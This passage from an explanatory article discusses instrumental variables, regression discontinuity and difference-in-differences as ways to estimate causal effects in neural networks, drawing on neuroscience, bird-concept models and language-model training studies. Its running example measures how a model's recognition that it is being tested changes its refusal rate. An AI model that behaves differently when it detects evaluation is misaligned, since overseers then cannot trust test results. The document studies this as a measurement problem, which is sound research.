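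The ratio assumes a linear effect. If the effect has an unknown shape $f$, researchers have to solve for $f$ using the condition that *An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation* (2025) gives, $E[Y \mid Z] = E[f(X) \mid Z]$. An instrument with two values supplies only two equations, which is enough to determine a straight line but not a curve.

### A prompt edit as the instrument

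In a language model, $X$ could be the activation along an evaluation-awareness direction, $Y$ the log-odds that the model refuses a request, and $U$ another attribute of the text, such as a formal tone. $Z$ could be a coin toss that decides whether the prompt contains a sentence announcing a test or an equally long sentence about something else. The coin toss guarantees independence, and a researcher can check relevance by running the model once on each version.

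Exclusion is much harder to defend. Let $h$ contain the activations at every token position in one layer, and let $\hat r$ be the direction of interest, scaled to length one. The edit changes $h$ by $\Delta h$. Part of this change lies along $\hat r$, and the rest, $\Delta h_\perp$, is perpendicular to it. If the output is approximately linear in $h$ with weights $g$, the Wald ratio is

$$\frac{g\cdot\Delta h}{\hat r\cdot\Delta h} = g\cdot\hat r + \frac{g\cdot\Delta h_\perp}{\hat r\cdot\Delta h}$$

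The first term is the effect of moving one unit along the direction, which is what the researcher wants to know. The second is the error from everything else the edit changes. Suppose $\Delta h$ has length 10 and a cosine similarity of 0.2 with $\hat r$. The edit then moves the activation 2 units along the direction, but 96 percent of its squared length is orthogonal to it. If the movement along $\hat r$ adds 1 to the log-odds of refusal and everything else adds 3, the ratio is $4/2 = 2$ per unit, four times the true effect of 0.5.

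Comparing several edits can reveal the problem. If one wording gives a ratio of 2 and another gives 6, at least one violates exclusion or the effect differs between them. Similar ratios would be weaker evidence that exclusion holds, because wordings that announce a test may all introduce the same unwanted changes, such as a more official tone.

Interpretability researchers have described related problems without using instruments. Lin and Liu use the term *pathway exclusivity* for the assumption that a patch activates no dormant pathway. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) considers whether a model's explanation of a decision draws on the cue that influenced the decision. Patching activations from the decision into the explanation may change the explanation for reasons unrelated to that cue. Lin and Liu borrow their disclosure rule from economics but explicitly do not propose importing instrumental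 variables.

### When activations can be set directly

Angrist needed the draft lottery because economists cannot assign people to military service, but a researcher can measure an activation's effect by changing it directly. *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (2026), for example, selects features that are associated with successful reasoning, describes that step as observational, and then tests the features by adding to the activations during a run. An instrument would estimate the same effect less precisely and require more assumptions.

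Instrumental variables are most useful when steering can make a concept more likely but can't set it directly. For example, nobody knows how to guarantee that a model recognizes a test, but a steering vector might make recognition more likely. Suppose researchers steer a random half of the runs. The model recognizes a test in 50 percent of the steered runs and 20 percent of the others, and it refuses in 42 percent of the steered runs and 30 percent of the others. The Wald ratio is $12/30 = 0.4$, which suggests that recognizing a test raises the chance of refusal by 40 percentage points.

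This figure applies to the runs in which steering changed whether the model recognized a test, assuming that steering never prevented recognition. It may not apply to prompts that the model always or never recognizes as tests. The vector must also be relevant, meaning that steering with it affects recognition. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) breaks down the effect of a small change along a direction into causal capacity, concept responsiveness and concept alignment, and measures these for 50 concepts in four language models. A vector that scores low on any of the three would probably be a weak instrument.

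Exclusion is again the main difficulty, because the vector may encode more than recognition. If an official tone in the vector produced 6 of the 12 extra points of refusal, the true effect of recognition would be 20 points instead of 40.

The researchers also need a way to measure recognition. Random error in a continuous measure doesn't bias the Wald ratio as long as the error is unrelated to the instrument, whereas it would usually make ordinary regression underestimate the effect. But a yes-or-no measure that misses half of all recognitions would show a rise from 10 to 25 percent, which would double the ratio to 0.8. A probe along the steering vector would be even worse. Adding the vector raises the probe's score whether or not the model recognizes anything, so the researchers need a different measure.

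### Instruments for neurons

Neuroscientists have more use for instrumental variables because they can rarely change one neuron and leave the others alone. In optogenetics, they make neurons sensitive to light and stimulate them with a laser. The light weakens with distance but reaches more neurons. In *Inferring causal connectivity from pairwise recordings and optogenetics*, Lepperød, Stöber and colleagues (2023) calculated that the total activation is greater 500 micrometers from the source than 100 micrometers from it. Like a prompt edit, the light changes many things that can each affect the outcome.

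Lepperød and colleagues simulated a case in which light excites neurons A and B, and only B drives a third neuron, C. A and C tend to fire together, so ordinary regression gives the false result that A drives C. Their instrument was the *refractory period*, a few milliseconds after a neuron fires when it is less able or unable to fire again. If A has fired just before a pulse of light, it cannot respond to the pulse, although B may. The Wald ratio is the difference in C's response between those pulses and the others, divided by the corresponding difference in A's response.

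This reduced the bias but did not remove it, and the estimate for A was slightly negative instead of zero. Independence holds only approximately, because ongoing network activity affects both whether A has just fired and how active C is. Subtracting C's activity from just before its response brought the estimate close to zero. Exclusion also holds only approximately, because a spike in the simulation influences its targets for 5 milliseconds. The spike that made a neuron refractory could therefore still affect its target while the researchers were measuring the response.

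In simulated networks of 200 neurons, the combined method was usually more accurate than regression for excitatory connections, but its errors grew as shared excitatory input became stronger. For inhibitory connections, regression with the same subtraction did better. The combined method needed about a million pulses to converge, which would take about 14 hours at an average of one pulse every 50 milliseconds. Lepperød and colleagues knew of no suitable recordings from real neurons with known connections, so they could not yet check the method outside simulations.

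Pospisil, Aragon and colleagues (2024), in *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome*, propose using the laser as the instrument. The experimenters control when it flickers, so the brain's activity cannot influence it. In a small simulation of two unconnected neurons that shared an unobserved input, ordinary regression showed a connection no matter how much data was used, while the instrumental-variable estimate converged to zero.

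They then simulated 121,327 neurons of a fly's brain and stimulated one of them. The instrument's estimates were right on average but so noisy that, even with the largest sample, they explained none of the variance in the true effects. To reduce the noise, the researchers used the connectome, a map of the fly's synapses, in which only about 0.01 percent of neuron pairs connect. Adding a statistical prior that effects between unconnected neurons are small or zero reduced the squared error at least tenfold, even though they had deliberately made the prior somewhat wrong.

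The fly study also clarifies what an instrument would estimate in a nonlinear network. In a more realistic simulation, the estimates converged to the Jacobian, which here describes how very small changes in each neuron affect the others. For a language model, a researcher can calculate the Jacobian for any prompt directly from the weights, without confounding or sampling error.

### Labels as instruments

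Bahadori and Heckerman (2020), in *Debiasing Concept-Based Explanations with Causal Analysis*, applied instruments to concepts in a neural network. Their network first predicts human-named concepts, such as a green back, from a photograph of a bird, and then predicts the species from those concepts. Bahadori and Heckerman worried that the setting of a photograph could affect both the picture and the annotator's judgment. In one picture of a pelagic cormorant, the colors and reflections led an annotator to mark the back as definitely green, a rating of 1, although the average for the species was 0.12.

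Their method comes from *two-stage regression*, which predicts the treatment from an instrument and then uses that prediction in place of the treatment. Here the instrument is the species label. They replace each photograph's concept ratings with the averages for its species, train the network to predict those averages from the picture, and then predict the species from the network's output. The debiased network rated the cormorant's back at 0.11. Across 200 species, the network's top five guesses included the correct one 49.3 percent of the time, up from 39.5 percent.

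The label clearly meets the relevance condition, because species differ in their features. Independence is doubtful. Bahadori and Heckerman assume that the confounders are unrelated to the label, but cormorants are waterbirds, so many pictures of them will include water. Averaging within a species removes the peculiarities of individual photographs but keeps the species' typical background.

Exclusion fails in their own causal model, which includes a direct path from the species to the picture because the named concepts don't describe everything about a bird. With one concept and linear effects, let the label change the true concept by $a$ per unit, the concept change a feature of the picture by $b$, and the label change that feature directly by $e$. The Wald ratio is then

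$$\frac{ab + e}{a} = b + \frac{e}{a}$$

To deal with this, they fit the path through the concepts first and use the direct path only for what remains. They are choosing to attribute everything both paths could explain to the concepts, and that choice does not identify $b$.

Their experiments don't resolve these doubts. In the synthetic data, the confounder is independent of the label and there is no direct path, so the method's conditions hold by construction. In the bird data, the averages contain information about the species, so training on them could make the concept predictions better at identifying species even if there was no confounding to remove. The method would be even riskier for a typical probing dataset, where the label is often correlated with the source and format of the text.

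### Constructing and testing instruments

Some researchers try to learn an instrument from the data. Dean, Fields and colleagues (2026), in *Towards causal effect estimation with learned instrument representations*, trained a network called ZNet to split the observed variables into a confounding part and a part that behaves like an instrument. Over 180 partly simulated datasets, ZNet's average error in the estimated effect was 41.2 percent, compared with 44.2 percent for a method that ignores hidden confounding, each with a standard error of 3 points. With a different second-stage method, ZNet's error was 54.4 percent. Dean and colleagues say the learned instruments may not be valid.

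One of ZNet's checks can fail to rule out invalid instruments. It encourages the learned instrument to be unrelated to the residual from regressing the outcome on the treatment and all the observed variables. If that regression is correct, the residual is uncorrelated with every function of the observed variables, including invalid instruments. A network trained to find instruments among a language model's activations could therefore pass the same check without finding a valid one.

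Economists more often start with a proposed instrument and test it for signs that it is invalid. *Negative Control Falsification Tests for Instrumental Variable Designs* (Danieli, Nevo and colleagues, 2025) surveyed highly cited instrumental-variable studies from five leading economics journals and found such tests in 51 percent of them. Most of these tests apply the logic of negative controls, for instance by checking that the instrument is unrelated to earlier outcomes.

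Such tests can also reject a valid instrument. One study used American wheat production as an instrument for food aid, to estimate whether aid causes conflict in recipient countries. Orange production depends on similar weather but doesn't provide food aid, so a link between oranges and conflict might mean that the weather affects conflict in some other way. The test has to control for wheat production, because good weather raises both crops and oranges would otherwise correlate with conflict even if wheat were a valid instrument. Danieli and colleagues found that only 24 percent of papers with this type of test reported controlling for the instrument.

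Researchers can test exclusion more directly when the instrument is a prompt edit. They can run the edited prompt, set the activation along $\hat r$ back to its value from the unedited prompt, and see whether the output still changes. If it does, the edit has another route to the output. Economists cannot run this test, because they cannot change a man's lottery number and hold his military service fixed. But researchers who can set the activation for this test can also measure its effect without an instrument. If the treatment is a latent concept that they can influence but not set, they cannot run the test.

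### Natural experiments in training

Researchers can use details of language model training as *natural experiments*, in which something other than the researcher assigns a treatment almost arbitrarily. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2025) studies whether a model assigns a higher probability to a string of characters, such as "hello", if the string is one token instead of two. Simply comparing strings inside and outside the vocabulary would be misleading, because tokenizers typically add common strings first.

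They used a *regression discontinuity* design. Common tokenizers add strings one at a time, in ranked order, and stop at a preset size such as 32,000. Strings just before and just after the cutoff should be very similar. If $k$ is a string's rank, $K$ is the cutoff and $Y$ is the average log-probability of its characters, the model is

$$E[Y \mid k] = f(k) + \psi \cdot 1[k \le K]$$

where $f$ is a smooth curve and $\psi$ is the jump at the cutoff. The main assumption is continuity, meaning that without the difference in tokenization, average log-probability would change smoothly with rank.

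In a model with 57 million parameters, the jump was 2.88 in natural-log units, so inclusion in the vocabulary made the characters about 17 times as probable. In a model with 850 million parameters, it was about 1, or a factor of 2.7. The estimates were unstable with windows smaller than 500 strings but stable with at least 1,000 on each side. Strictly, they apply only to strings near the cutoff, though Lesci and colleagues suggest they may extend further because the trend with rank was almost flat.

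The order of training data provides another natural experiment. To measure memorization, Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, compared saved copies of the Pythia models from different points in training. A model usually gets better at predicting a text after training on it, but it also gets better at predicting text in general. *Difference-in-differences* subtracts the general improvement:

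$$\tau = (\bar Y_{\text{after}} - \bar Y_{\text{before}})_{\text{trained}} - (\bar Y_{\text{after}} - \bar Y_{\text{before}})_{\text{held out}}$$

Here $\bar Y$ is the average log-likelihood of a set of texts. If it rises by 5 for the texts used in training and by 3 for the held-out texts, memorization accounts for 2 of the 5.

This requires *parallel trends*, meaning both sets would have improved equally without training on either, and *no anticipation*, meaning that training on a text has no effect before it happens. Developers shuffle the training data, which makes both assumptions plausible. Lesci and colleagues tested models on about 14,300 training texts and 2,000 held-out ones at 96 points in training. Memorization was stronger and lasted longer in larger models, and the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, showed no lasting memorization. By the end of the first pass through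 the data, the models had forgotten many of the earlier texts and remembered the most recent ones best.

Both designs identify effects of training choices on the probabilities a model assigns to text. Neither requires measuring an internal concept or identifies such a concept's effect on behavior. In principle, researchers could measure how tokenization affects an activation by using the activation as the outcome, for example by testing whether a probe's score jumps at the vocabulary cutoff. But using the cutoff as an instrument to estimate the activation's effect on behavior would violate the exclusion restriction, because splitting a string into two tokens changes many other activations too.

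The direction that represents a concept may also change during training, so a difference in a probe's scores between saved copies of a model could mean that the concept became stronger or that the old probe no longer fits. It is also hard to find a suitable cutoff for a concept like honesty. A tokenizer includes or excludes each string according to a known rule, but no comparable rule determines whether a model learns to represent honesty.
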